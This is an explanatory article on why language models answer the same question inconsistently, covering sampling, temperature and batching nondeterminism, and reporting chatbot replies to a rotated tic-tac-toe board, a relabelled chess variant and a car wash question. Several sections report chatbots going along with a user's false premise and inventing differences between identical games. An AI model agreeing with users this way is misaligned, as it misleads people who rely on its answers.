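# Inconsistent answers from language models to altered versions of simple puzzles

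## Why does a chatbot answer the same question differently each time?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are computer programs that write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Someone who types the same question into two new chats will nearly always get two different wordings, and occasionally two opposite answers. This happens mainly because the program picks its words partly at random.

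This variation does little harm with most questions, since two wordings of a correct answer serve equally well. It matters more with puzzles, especially slightly altered versions of familiar riddles or games, because the model may give either the well-known answer to the original or the right answer to the new version. The same can happen with an everyday question that has a stock answer. For example, people have asked many chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash a short distance away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but a short distance usually suggests walking, and the same model may give either answer.

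A *sample* is one complete answer from a model. Repeated samples are separate answers to an identical prompt (the text that the model receives), each produced with no memory of earlier ones. The *verdict* is the final answer in a sample, such as "walk" or "drive", apart from the reasoning around it. The *success rate* is the probability that one sample gives the right verdict, and *inconsistency* means that the same model gives different verdicts on the identical prompt. If a question has only two possible verdicts, a model with a success rate of zero is perfectly consistent, because it always gives the same wrong one. A user who has seen one wrong answer cannot tell whether the model always gives that verdict or varies between verdicts.

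### Tokens, probabilities and temperature

A model reads and writes *tokens*, which are short pieces of text: a common word, part of a rarer word, a punctuation mark. To produce the next token, the program computes a score, the *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. It then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, give the formula, in which *y* stands for a logit and *T* for the temperature:

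probability of token *i* = exp(*yᵢ* / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*yⱼ* / *T*)

The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation on the longer text. A reply of a few paragraphs takes several hundred draws.

Suppose the next word can only be "drive", with a logit of 2, or "walk", with a logit of 1. At *T* = 1, the weights are exp(2) = 7.39 and exp(1) = 2.72, so "drive" has a probability of 7.39 / 10.11, or 0.73, and "walk" has 0.27. Dividing by *T* = 0.5 doubles the logits to 4 and 2. The weights become 54.60 and 7.39, and the probability of "drive" rises to 0.88. A temperature above 1 lowers the probability of "drive", to 0.67 at *T* = 1.4. The formula is undefined at *T* = 0, so at that setting software always picks the most likely token.

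Temperature changes how far apart the probabilities are, but never their order. If "walk", the wrong word, had the higher logit in the example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would raise its probability from 0.73 to 0.88, and at zero it would appear every time. A low temperature makes answers more consistent, but whether the consistent answer is right depends on the logits. This is a reason to be careful with documentation's usual description of temperature as a dial between precision and creativity, which the University of New Mexico notes in its teaching material on language models.

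Many current models give users no way to turn off random sampling. Ordinary chat windows generally have no temperature control, and programmers are losing theirs. Anthropic, which makes Claude, sets the temperature to 1.0 by default in its code library. Its *Release notes* (2026) add that Claude Haiku 5.5, launched in October 2026, can reject a request that includes a temperature. In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message saying that the model accepts only the default value of 1.

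### How one early word settles the verdict

Each token becomes part of the input for all the tokens after it. An unlucky random choice of token near the start can therefore make the whole answer wrong, because the model generates the rest to fit the earlier text.

Early chatbots showed this clearly because they tended to answer first and explain afterwards. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023) reports that on its test questions, GPT-4 opened with "Yes" or "No" in 95.67% of answers, and ChatGPT in 98.40%. The questions took several steps to work out, but the model had to choose its answer in a single step. It then produced a justification for whichever word had come up.

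The token that decides the answer can come before the answer is stated. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, looked for such tokens in answers from GPT-3.5. At each position in an answer, they substituted every alternative token to which the model gave a probability of at least 5%. They then generated 30 continuations from each alternative and recorded the final answers. They call a token a forking token if the mix of final answers shifts abruptly there. They introduce the idea with a question about who the British head of state is. A model that has written "The current year is 2021" goes on to name Queen Elizabeth, while one that has written "2024" instead names King Charles.

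In one real case, a model answering a physics question was about to state an acceleration and gave the digit 9 a probability of 54% and the digit 8 a probability of 29%. The 9 began the wrong option, 9.8 m/s², although the model's own equation in the previous sentence gave the correct one, 8.9 m/s². Halving the temperature would have raised the odds in favour of the wrong digit from about 1.9 to 1 to about 3.5 to 1.

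In the other case, about an actress, continuations sampled before the 34th token most often ended with the correct answer, Robin Tunney. The most likely word at that token was "Mia", and nearly every continuation from there ended with Mia Sara, which was wrong. The answer under study was generated at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most likely token, so it ended with Mia Sara even though random sampling most often gave Robin Tunney.

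Bigelow and colleagues found at least one abrupt shift in 27% to 43% of the questions in each of four mathematics and knowledge sets. The share was 63% on a task of joining the last letters of names, and zero on a simple coin-flip task. These percentages are rough because each set had only 30 questions and the model tested, GPT-3.5, is old. Some of the shifts occurred at tokens as innocuous as an opening bracket.

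Newer chatbots often run on *reasoning models*, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, but the answer often settles well before the model states it. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) interrupted the working after every sentence and forced an immediate answer. With Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, the forced answer changed at some point in only 32% of queries, and the model wrote about 760 more tokens on average after the last change. On multiple-choice questions, about half of the answers stayed the same as the one the model gave before any working.

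*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that agents typically commit to an action about halfway through their reasoning (median 0.49 of its length). The chance that the preferred action would change from one checkpoint to the next fell from 13.3% in the first tenth of the reasoning to 1.9% in the last.

*When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) defines commitment precisely for yes/no questions. At each token, it subtracts the model's score for continuing with "no" from its score for "yes". Commitment is the first point at which this difference favours the eventual answer by a sufficient margin and does not flip afterwards. Answer onset is the first token at which a reader can tell what the answer is. When commitment comes before answer onset, the working between them no longer affects the answer. Two samples can therefore diverge in the first half of a long chain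 of working, at a word with no visible connection to the answer.

### What a success rate of 0.7 looks like to users

Together, these draws give each model a certain success rate on each puzzle. If two users independently ask a model a puzzle with two possible verdicts, and its success rate is 0.7, both get the right verdict with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both get the wrong one with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. In the remaining 42% of cases, one gets the right verdict and the other the wrong one. One user may then accurately report the failure online while the other replies, just as accurately, that the chatbot answered correctly.

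A streak of right answers can mislead in the same way. A model that answers correctly 70% of the time will get three right in a row 34% of the time, so a tester who stops there will pass it about one time in three. It will get ten right in a row only about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰ = 0.028), so ten tries are a much better test. Testers can use confidence intervals to work out how many samples a firm estimate needs.

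Two users who ask a model the same question are most likely to disagree when its success rate is 0.5, where the chance of disagreement is 50%. That chance falls to 9.5% at a success rate of 0.95. It is also 9.5% at a success rate of 0.05, where nearly everyone gets the wrong answer, so agreement among users is not evidence that the model is right.

### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical output

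The same prompt often gives different text even at temperature zero, where there is no random draw to cause the difference. Anthropic warns programmers that even at 0.0 "the results will not be fully deterministic". Horace He explained the main cause in September 2025 in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab.

The variation starts with rounding. Computers hold most numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits, and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, the result is 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding. If it does the subtraction first, the result is 0.1. Horace He added eight numbers whose true sum is zero in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals. A language model performs an enormous number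 of additions for every token.

Rounding alone would not make answers vary if the additions always happened in the same order. People often attribute the changing order to graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which most models run, because their many cores work in parallel and may finish in any order. He tested that idea by running one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, and the results were identical to the last bit.

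The cause is *batching*. A server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. The low-level routines that do the arithmetic, called kernels, split up their sums differently for different batch sizes. The same prompt therefore gets very slightly different logits when the server is busy than when it is quiet.

Such a difference is usually too small to matter, but when the two most likely tokens are almost tied, it can change which one the model picks, and the texts then differ from that token on. Thinking Machines Lab tested how often this happens by asking Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per answer. The model produced 80 distinct completions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens.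 At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

Hardware is another source of variation. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports output identical to the last bit when the chip model, the software, the number format of the weights, and the division of work among several GPUs stayed fixed. Batch size also mattered. Yuan et al. (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, attribute much of the variation to low numerical precision and propose storing the weights in 16-bit form but doing all calculations in 32-bit. A company that runs one model on several kinds of chip cannot easily give every user the same text.

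Most of these differences are in wording, but some change the final answer. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, measured how often this happens when they ran SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, at temperature zero on the 1,319 school mathematics problems in the GSM8K test. When they changed only the load on the server, the answer changed on 33 problems, or 2.5%.

### Ten runs at supposedly deterministic settings

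Atil and colleagues found much larger effects in commercial and other hosted services. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama-3-70B, Llama-3-8B and Mixtral-8x7B on eight multiple-choice tasks from two standard benchmarks, ranging from following directions to college mathematics and European history. They set the temperature to zero, fixed the *seed* (the starting number for the random generator), and ran every task ten times, both with and without a few worked examples in the prompt.

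They defined two measures. TARr@10, the total agreement rate for raw output, is the percentage of questions on which all ten answers match character for character. TARa@10 is the percentage on which all ten give the same verdict, whatever the wording and whether or not the verdict is right. They also counted the questions that a model got right in at least one run and those that it got right in all ten. These are some of the results with worked examples in the prompt, in percent of questions:

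| Model and task | Same text in all ten runs (TARr@10) | Same verdict in all ten (TARa@10) | Right at least once | Right every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, logical deduction | 36.8 | 99.6 | 100 | 99.6 |
| GPT-4o, college mathematics | 0 | 50 | 88 | 44 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, college mathematics | 76 | 89 | 39 | 34 |
| Llama-3-70B, college mathematics | 0 | 25 | 85 | 22 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, college mathematics | 0 | 7 | 75 | 3 |

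On logical deduction, GPT-4o changed its wording on most questions but almost never changed its final answer, so the variation was harmless. In college mathematics, it gave the same final answer in all ten runs on only half of the 100 questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo looks far more consistent there, with 89% agreement, but it was much less accurate. It never got 61 of the questions right, while GPT-4o missed only 12 in all ten runs.

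Overall accuracy, the figure a benchmark table would report, changed less from run to run than the correctness of individual answers, because some answers went from right to wrong while others went from wrong to right. Even so, the best and worst of ten runs differed by 5 to 15 percentage points on some tasks, so a single run could easily rank two models in the wrong order.

Atil and colleagues could only guess at the cause because other companies operated the servers. They suspected batching and similar speed-ups. One check supports this, since Llama-3-8B gave identical results on their own GPUs with such optimisations off. They also found that agreement fell as answers grew longer, which fits this explanation because a longer text has more near-ties between possible next words.

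Their figures are still far above the 2.5% that Xin and colleagues reported, and the gap may have several causes. Ten runs give more chances for a difference than one comparison does, and the tasks and models differ. The researchers also used a program with many hand-written rules to extract the verdict from each answer, so a change of format may sometimes have counted as a change of verdict. The disagreement rates show that the problem existed on the hosted models of that time, but not how large it is on a current one.

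### Whether the fix has caught on

The remedy in the Thinking Machines Lab post is a set of *batch-invariant* kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but the server ran more slowly. A test load on a smaller model took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix, and 42 seconds with an improved version.

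Open-source developers took up the idea quickly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a deterministic mode for SGLang on 22 September, within weeks of the post. vLLM, the other leading program of this kind, has one too, but it is still in beta and the operator has to switch it on. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* lists dozens of models on which the developers have verified it. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek went further and built batch-invariant kernels into its own training and serving software. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports very little loss of speed and gives debugging and stable training as the reasons for using them.

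The fix, deterministic operation, has stayed out of everyday service because it is slow. *LLM-42* (2026) describes it as largely confined to debugging and verification. In one of the paper's tests, a single request that needed determinism forced the whole batch onto slower kernels and cut the server's output by 56%. Xin and colleagues measured the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM and found that they take 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings. Their method, published in November 2026, reduces this to 1.04 to 1.17 times, so speed may soon stop being the obstacle.

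Large providers currently promise little about repeatable answers. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* says that a fixed seed produces the same response to repeated requests only on a "best effort" basis, with no guarantee of deterministic output.

Making a chatbot repeat its answers exactly would not make it reliable on puzzles. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* lists random sampling among the features its deterministic mode supports, and the instructions for vLLM show an example with a temperature of 0.7 and a fixed seed. The draw is still random, but the seed makes the computer repeat it. If a model solves a puzzle 70% of the time, one seed will give the right verdict every time and another the wrong verdict every time, and across many seeds the model will still fail in three cases out of ten.

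### Differences that come from the product

So far, this section has covered one model given the same prompt each time. Two people who use the same chatbot app often have different models and different prompts, so their answers may differ for reasons other than chance.

The model receives more than the user's question. Companies put a *system prompt* before it, which contains standing instructions that the user normally does not see, and another firm's app built on the same model will have a different one. Users can also add their own instructions. Claude, for instance, lets people save text about how it should respond, which Anthropic's notes call "Instructions for Claude". Earlier messages in a chat are also part of the input, so someone who asks about the car wash after discussing fuel costs has sent a different prompt from someone who asks about it at the start of a chat.

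Web search brings in text that changes from day to day. Once a puzzle becomes famous, a search may turn up a page that explains the answer. Access to the web also varies. Since 20 October 2026, an organisation that uses Anthropic's developer platform has been able to switch off, for all its members, the tool that fetches web pages.

The model may also differ. Chat products can send questions to different models under one product name, depending on the user's subscription or how difficult the question appears. Safety systems can also change which model answers. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, a developer can have requests automatically sent to another model if Opus 5.5 declines them.

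New versions arrive quickly. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Fable 5.2 between 22 September and 9 November 2026. A new version can have different default settings. The default effort level was "high" for Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic lowered it to "medium" for Opus 5.5, although the newer model tends to think more at any given level.

Those changes were public, but others happen quietly. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, tells its customers that "under-the-hood updates" to a model may stop a seed from reproducing earlier answers. A user who gets "walk" in March and "drive" in June may have received two samples from one model or answers from two different models, and can't tell which from the chat window.

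None of this counts as inconsistency as defined above, because either the prompt or the model has changed. To measure the effect of sampling alone, a tester must send the same text repeatedly to one named version of a model, with an empty history, the same system prompt and web search off, and collect the answers within a short period. Screenshots of two people's chats meet few of these conditions.

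## What did chatbots say about tic-tac-toe on a rotated board?

In tic-tac-toe, two players take turns writing X or O in a 3 × 3 grid, and the first to get three in a row wins. In January 2025 the American economist Gary Smith told several chatbots about a "new version" with the grid rotated by 90 degrees, and asked them which direction of rotation would be better and which would be harder. Rotating the grid makes no difference to the game, but the chatbots described differences at length. Other people who then tried the puzzle often got better answers.

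### Why the rotation changes nothing

If rows are numbered from the top and columns from the left, a clockwise quarter turn moves the square in row *r*, column *c* to row *c*, column 4 − *r*. The top-left corner (1, 1) goes to the top-right corner (1, 3), the middle of the top edge (1, 2) goes to the middle of the right edge (2, 3), and the centre stays in place.

A player wins by filling any of the three rows, three columns or two diagonals. Rotating the board a quarter turn clockwise turns row 1 into column 3, row 2 into column 2 and row 3 into column 1. The columns become rows, and the two diagonals change places. Every winning line becomes another winning line, so each good move on the old board has an equally good counterpart on the new one. *The Geometry of Logic* (2026) uses this fact to expand a small set of training data. The researchers applied all the rotations and reflections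 of the square to 10 tic-tac-toe positions and got 76 different boards without changing who had won.

The empty grid also looks the same after a quarter turn in either direction, because its two vertical lines become horizontal and its two horizontal lines become vertical. Someone who sits down after the turn cannot tell that it has happened, so it cannot make the game harder, easier or fresher. Only something extra on the board, such as numbers in the squares, would reveal the turn.

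### Smith's conversations

Smith is an emeritus professor at Pomona College and a long-standing critic of claims about artificial intelligence. He first asked the question to o1, OpenAI's reasoning model at the time, in the Mind Matters article *AGI Is Not Already Here. LLMs Are Still Not Even Intelligent* (2025). In a second Mind Matters article, *Some Lessons From DeepSeek, Compared With Other Chatbots*, he also asked DeepSeek, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini Flash.

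He sent each chatbot four messages. The first said he wanted to discuss a new version called 90-degree tic-tac-toe, and the second explained that the grid was rotated 90 degrees to the right. He then asked whether rotating the grid to the right or to the left would be better, and which would be more difficult for expert players.

| Chatbot | On the rotated game | Harder for experts |
|---|---|---|
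| o1 | The gameplay might stay the same, but the experience could be new | Left |
| DeepSeek | Players might be disoriented and miss chances to win | Left |
| Copilot | Players have to think differently about their moves | Left |
| Gemini Flash | The aim is the same, but the strategy changes significantly | No direction in the published extract |

The right answer to the last question is "neither". DeepSeek justified its choice by citing expert players' muscle memory, and Copilot by claiming that left rotations are less common. Smith thought the puzzle was almost certainly not in any of the models' training data, and took the replies as evidence that the models did not understand the words they produced. However, each chatbot was tested in only one conversation. The o1 replies in the two articles are identical, so they count once.

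Smith tried again in August 2025, days after OpenAI released GPT-5 and Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, compared the model to a PhD-level expert. Mind Matters published the transcript in *ChatGPT-5 Tries Out “Rotated” Tic-Tac-Toe. You Be the Judge…* In response to GPT-5's question about when the rotation took place, Smith answered that it happened once, before the game started. The January wording had not specified the timing.

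GPT-5 correctly wrote that every winning line maps to another winning line, and that the game is identical to the standard one for an AI or a perfect human player. In the same reply, it wrote that the rotation makes the game harder for ordinary people because it breaks their visual habits. When Smith asked for a ranking, GPT-5 listed a right turn as the most confusing, then a left turn, then a half turn.

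GPT-5 correctly explained that a right turn moves the top row to the right-hand column and a left turn moves it to the left-hand column, which it considered closer to the way people read. But a player looking at an empty grid has no reason to care which squares used to be the top row. GPT-5 then offered to draw the rotated boards, and the pictures were garbled, as Futurism also reported.

The ranking contradicts the answers from January, when three chatbots called the left turn harder. The models and wording were different, so this report doesn't count the contradiction as inconsistency. But it shows that once a chatbot has accepted that one direction must be harder, the puzzle itself does little to determine which one it picks.

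In Mind Matters' *What Kind of a “PhD-level Expert” Is ChatGPT 5.0?* (2025), Smith denied cherry-picking. He had given GPT-5 three prompts, on tic-tac-toe, a car loan and a labelled drawing of a possum, and had reported all three results, so they were not the worst of dozens of attempts. However, he tried each prompt only once, and he already knew that earlier chatbots had done badly on the tic-tac-toe question.

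### A chess variant whose changes cancel out

Smith's puzzle simplified one about chess. Abhijit Mahabal, a computer scientist at Pinterest, had described a variant called "NB-inverted chess" to o1. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter forwarded the conversation to Smith and suggested a further twist. Mind Matters printed both parts.

In ordinary chess, the pieces at each end of the back row stand in the order rook, knight, bishop. Mahabal made two changes: the knights and bishops swap places, and they also swap moves. The piece next to the rook is now a bishop, but it moves like a knight, so a player can do exactly what was possible before from every square. Hofstadter's addition was to recarve the pieces, so that the knight looks like a bishop and the bishop like a knight. The piece next to the rook changes as follows:

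| Version | Name | Shape | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | Knight | Knight | Knight's |
| After Mahabal's two changes | Bishop | Bishop | Knight's |
| After Hofstadter's third change | Bishop | Knight | Knight's |

After the third change, only the name is different. Anyone who looked at the board would see ordinary chess and could play it without instructions.

o1 replied to the first version that the variant added complexity and pitfalls that regular chess does not have. It worked on the second version for 28 seconds and wrote 1,406 words, ending with advice that players look for "brand-new tactics".

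The second failure is worse, because Hofstadter's change leaves nothing unfamiliar to cause a mistake. With only Mahabal's changes, the board does look odd, because a piece shaped like a bishop jumps like a knight, and an experienced player might well make a mistake. The model o1 was right about that, although it was wrong about the new pitfalls.

### What other users found

The statistician Andrew Gelman reprinted the four-chatbot test in his blog post *AI can solve math olympiad problems but flunks tic-tac-toe*, and readers posted their own attempts underneath.

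One reader asked ChatGPT for a concise answer. It replied that rotating the board in either direction "keeps the game identical", then added that rotating it to the right might feel more intuitive to people who read from left to right. Claude gave another reader a full explanation of rotational symmetry and ended by saying that some players might find winning lines harder to spot.

Two readers tried o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, and got very different results. In one reader's test, it answered at once that rotating the board made no strategic difference, and it named the mathematical group of the square's eight symmetries. It suggested only that the rotation might confuse newcomers or give the game a fresh look.

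The other reader first played an ordinary game with o3-mini, using numbered squares, and then got much the same answers as Smith. When the reader told the model that the two games were the same, it replied that they were different. The reader then asked for a combination that wins only in the original game and one that wins only in the new game. The model worked through both questions correctly and now called the games "essentially identical" mathematically, but still claimed there was a subtle difference in perception.

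Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in its concise mode, gave the best reply. It said that the rotated game was functionally identical to the usual one and asked whether any other rules had changed. It answered the question about experts by saying that neither direction would affect difficulty and that the choice was "purely aesthetic". The reader who posted the reply considered it completely right.

Gelman disagreed, because the grid looks the same either way and there is no aesthetic choice to make. He also objected to "functionally identical", because the game *is* regular tic-tac-toe. By contrast, he said, swapping the black and white squares on a chessboard could conceivably put players off. His standard is strict, since "functionally identical" is true and a person who said it would probably be thought to understand the puzzle.

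In early 2026, readers reported more results under another of Gelman's posts, *Retroactively Validated Hype*, which reprinted the chess and tic-tac-toe conversations. One wrote that GPT-5.2, in its thinking mode, immediately recognized the trick in the chess puzzle. Another tried Gemini 3 and found that the default fast version failed, while the thinking version corrected the mistake when asked to repeat the exercise. That reader cautioned that the puzzle and its solution were by then on the web, so a model could have gotten them from its training data or a search.

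DeepSeek still failed on Mahabal's two changes. It predicted that all the classic openings would vanish and, at one point, put the bishops on c1 and f1, their usual squares, although the prompt had moved them next to the rooks. The game would have been different if the pieces had swapped moves without swapping places. The reader had also ended the prompt with "Is this exciting?", which invites enthusiasm.

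Gemini 3 Pro correctly said that rotating a tic-tac-toe board once before the game changes nothing, but it also said that rotating the board after every move makes the game far more complex. The second claim is wrong if the marks rotate with the board, since the players can keep track of the same lines after each rotation. When a different reader asked ChatGPT about "90 degree noughts and crosses", it assumed that the board rotates during play and gave four reasons why the players could not just rotate the sheet of paper.

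### Questions that take a difference for granted

One of Gelman's readers objected that such tests are close to meaningless because companies train chatbots to be helpful and agreeable, so a chatbot will play along with a trick question. The reader predicted that a chatbot would answer correctly if asked directly whether rotating the board 90 degrees produces an equivalent game.

The objection has some merit, because several of Smith's questions contain a *presupposition*, or unstated assumption. "Which will be more difficult for expert players?" presupposes that one direction is more difficult, and the request to rank three rotations presupposes that they differ. Another reader took talk of tic-tac-toe "experts" as a sign that chatbots lack any real idea of the game, but Smith's question had introduced the experts.

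Gelman replied that Smith's opening message was not playful, and that playing along was exactly what the example demonstrated. He wrote that this may be obvious to specialists, but that many people credit chatbots with understanding they do not have. Elsewhere he compared the replies to the work of a student who writes without paying attention to the question. In *Retroactively Validated Hype* he suggested that the chatbot might give a more reasonable answer if someone told it to focus and explained that the chess pieces only had new labels, but he had not tried this.

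Controlled experiments confirm that presuppositions have a strong effect. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) compares several ways of putting a falsehood into a prompt for Minerva-7B, a small model. The model left the falsehood uncorrected in 18 of 25 cases when the prompt presupposed it, for example by asking how many inhabitants "London, capital of France" has. It did so in 3 cases when the prompt openly stated the falsehood as a premise, and in only 1 when the prompt asked a leading question about it.

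Larger models that reason step by step also have this weakness. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) reports that they failed to challenge between 37% and 70% of false claims when the queries presupposed those claims most strongly. The researchers read 240 of the failures from two models and found that in 57% of them, the model expressed uncertainty in its reasoning but still supported the claim.

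Presupposition explains only part of Smith's results. His second message in January described the game without asking a question, and Gemini Flash replied that the rotation significantly altered the strategy. In August he asked GPT-5 whether the rotation made the game harder for humans, a question it could have answered with "no", and GPT-5 said yes. The ranking came only after that. The objection still partly applies, because presenting an unchanged game as "new" implies a difference.

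The conversation format added to the problem because a chatbot's input includes its own earlier replies. Once it has called the rotated game a fresh challenge, it tends to keep treating it as one. A reader who responded to the long o3-mini conversation had noticed this effect and got much better answers by starting a new chat.

Training a model to challenge its users more often can make it less reliable when they are right. *Don't ‘Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) found that methods for rejecting false presuppositions consistently made models worse at questions whose presuppositions were true. The main cause was a fact-checking step that tended to reject whatever it couldn't verify.

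Some models have nevertheless become much more likely to object. Peter Gostev's BullshitBench tests whether models challenge nonsensical questions. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models from every company accepted such prompts at least half the time before the third quarter of 2025. Late that year, new Claude models began to push back more than 70% of the time. Smith's conversations all took place before this change.

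### Same game, or harder for humans?

Under a lenient scoring rule, a reply is right if the chatbot says, without further prompting, that the rotated game is the same game. Under a strict rule, the reply must also not describe any effect on the players.

| Conversation about tic-tac-toe | Lenient rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| o1, DeepSeek, Copilot and Gemini Flash (Smith) | All four fail | All four fail |
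| GPT-5 (Smith) | Pass | Fail |
| ChatGPT, concise | Pass | Fail |
| Claude, version not given | Pass | Fail |
| o3-mini, after a game with numbered squares | Fail | Fail |
| o3-mini, fresh question | Pass | Fail |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, concise | Pass | Pass |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Pass | Pass |

Six of these eleven conversations pass under the lenient rule and two under the strict one. Gelman would also fail Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for the phrase "purely aesthetic". Gemini 3 Pro may have passed because the posted exchange doesn't include a question about human players, which GPT-5 got wrong. The two o3-mini conversations get different results under the lenient rule and the same result under the strict one, so whether the model wavered depends on which rule is used.

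BullshitBench has a middle grade for mixed replies. According to Arena, three language models grade each answer green for clear pushback, amber for partial pushback or red for accepting the nonsense, and the final score is the average. The three models agree only about 80% of the time. GPT-5's reply to Smith, which gave the right mathematics and then a made-up psychological explanation, seems to fit the amber grade.

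The readers' reports don't give a success rate for any model, because the readers used different models and settings and changed the wording. One o3-mini user had set standing instructions that included asking clarifying questions, while the other had a whole game in the chat history. Random sampling may explain some of the difference between their results, but nobody can tell how much. Readers also chose what to post, and someone whose chatbot repeated Smith's results had less reason to report it.

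Repeating the test properly is harder with a conversation than with a single question. Even if a tester sends the same four messages every time, the chatbot's first reply will vary, so the second message will have a different context. The tester can treat the whole conversation as one sample, which measures what users would experience, or save one set of early replies and repeatedly sample only the last answer, which isolates the variation in that reply.

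No one appears to have published either kind of test for the rotated board or the chess variant. No one seems to have published results from models released in late 2026 either, so the reports on GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 are the most recent.

The nearest measured test has models play disguised versions of tic-tac-toe instead of discussing them. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) includes a version with other letters in place of X and O, and one based on the numbers 1 to 9. Those numbers fit into a 3 × 3 grid so that every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15:

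| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |

Claiming three numbers that add up to 15 is the same as getting three in a row in tic-tac-toe. The models often adapted their play to the disguised game, which suggests that they were not relying only on memorised positions. In the milder versions, they often named the original game in their working, so they may still have drawn on remembered strategy. They named it far less often when the game was disguised more heavily, for example as a story.

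*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) has models evaluate chess positions without pawns before and after a half turn of the board. The models answer with a number, which avoids disputes about wording. Pawns are the only pieces whose moves depend on which way they face, so without them both versions should get the same value. In 223 of the 500 pairs, the positions are not exactly equivalent because the original allows castling, a special move of king and rook, and the rotated one does not.

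## How often do models change their answer to the car wash question?

In February 2026 a Mastodon user called Kévin told four chat assistants that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked whether he should walk or drive. Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking, which would have left the car at home. His post drew 943 comments on the programmers' forum Hacker News, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026).

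The tic-tac-toe puzzle took a whole conversation, and people disagreed about how to mark the replies. The car wash question is a single prompt with two possible answers, so testers can send it many times and count how often each one comes up.

### One call each, then ten

*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) dates the post to 15 February. Four days later, the company Opper published a test of 53 models. It ran the test through the gateway it sells to developers, a service that passes their requests on to many companies' models.

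In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich reports that each model received the question with no system prompt. It had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give its reasoning in a separate field. All other settings stayed at the provider's defaults. Each model answered once, and then ten more times with no memory of earlier calls.

When asked once, 11 models chose "drive", the correct answer, and 42 chose "walk". One of Anthropic's nine models, one of OpenAI's twelve and three of Google's eight were correct. All the models from Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek answered incorrectly.

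The ten further calls gave these scores:

| Right answers in ten calls | Models |
|---|---|
| 10 | Grok-4, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite |
| 8 | GLM-5, Grok-4-1 Reasoning |
| 7 | GPT-5 |
| 6 | GLM-4.7 |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 |
| 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, GLM-4.7 Flash, Sonar Pro |
| 2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro EU, MiniMax M2.1, Kimi K2 Thinking |
| 1 | DeepSeek v3.2, GPT-OSS 20B, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2 Thinking Turbo |
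| 0 | 33 models, among them GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and every Llama and Mistral model |

Five models were always right, 15 gave both right and wrong answers, and 33 were always wrong. Newer models did not always do better. GPT-5 scored 7, while its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.

Wunderlich writes that the results "got worse" with repetition, because only 5 of the 11 models that passed the first time stayed right. But the overall share of right answers hardly moved. It was 21% in the first round (11 of 53) and 20% in the second (106 of 530). Repetition mainly changed what the test showed about individual models:

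- Sonar, from Perplexity, was right on the first call and wrong on all ten later ones.
- Kimi K2.5 was right on the first call and then split five to five.
- GPT-5 was right on the first call and then wrong three times in ten.
- GLM-4.7 was wrong on the first call and then right six times in ten.

Chance alone could explain Sonar's odd record. A model with a success rate of one in eleven would give one right answer followed by ten wrong ones about 3.5% of the time, so one such case among the 53 models tested is unsurprising. Perplexity's models also search the web, so the text they worked from may have changed between calls.

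Over all eleven calls, 16 of the 53 models gave both answers. For 49 models, the first call matched the majority of the later ten. The exceptions were Sonar, Sonar Pro, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5, whose later ten calls split evenly. One call per model was therefore enough to show that most models fail, but not to distinguish GPT-5 from Claude Opus 4.6.

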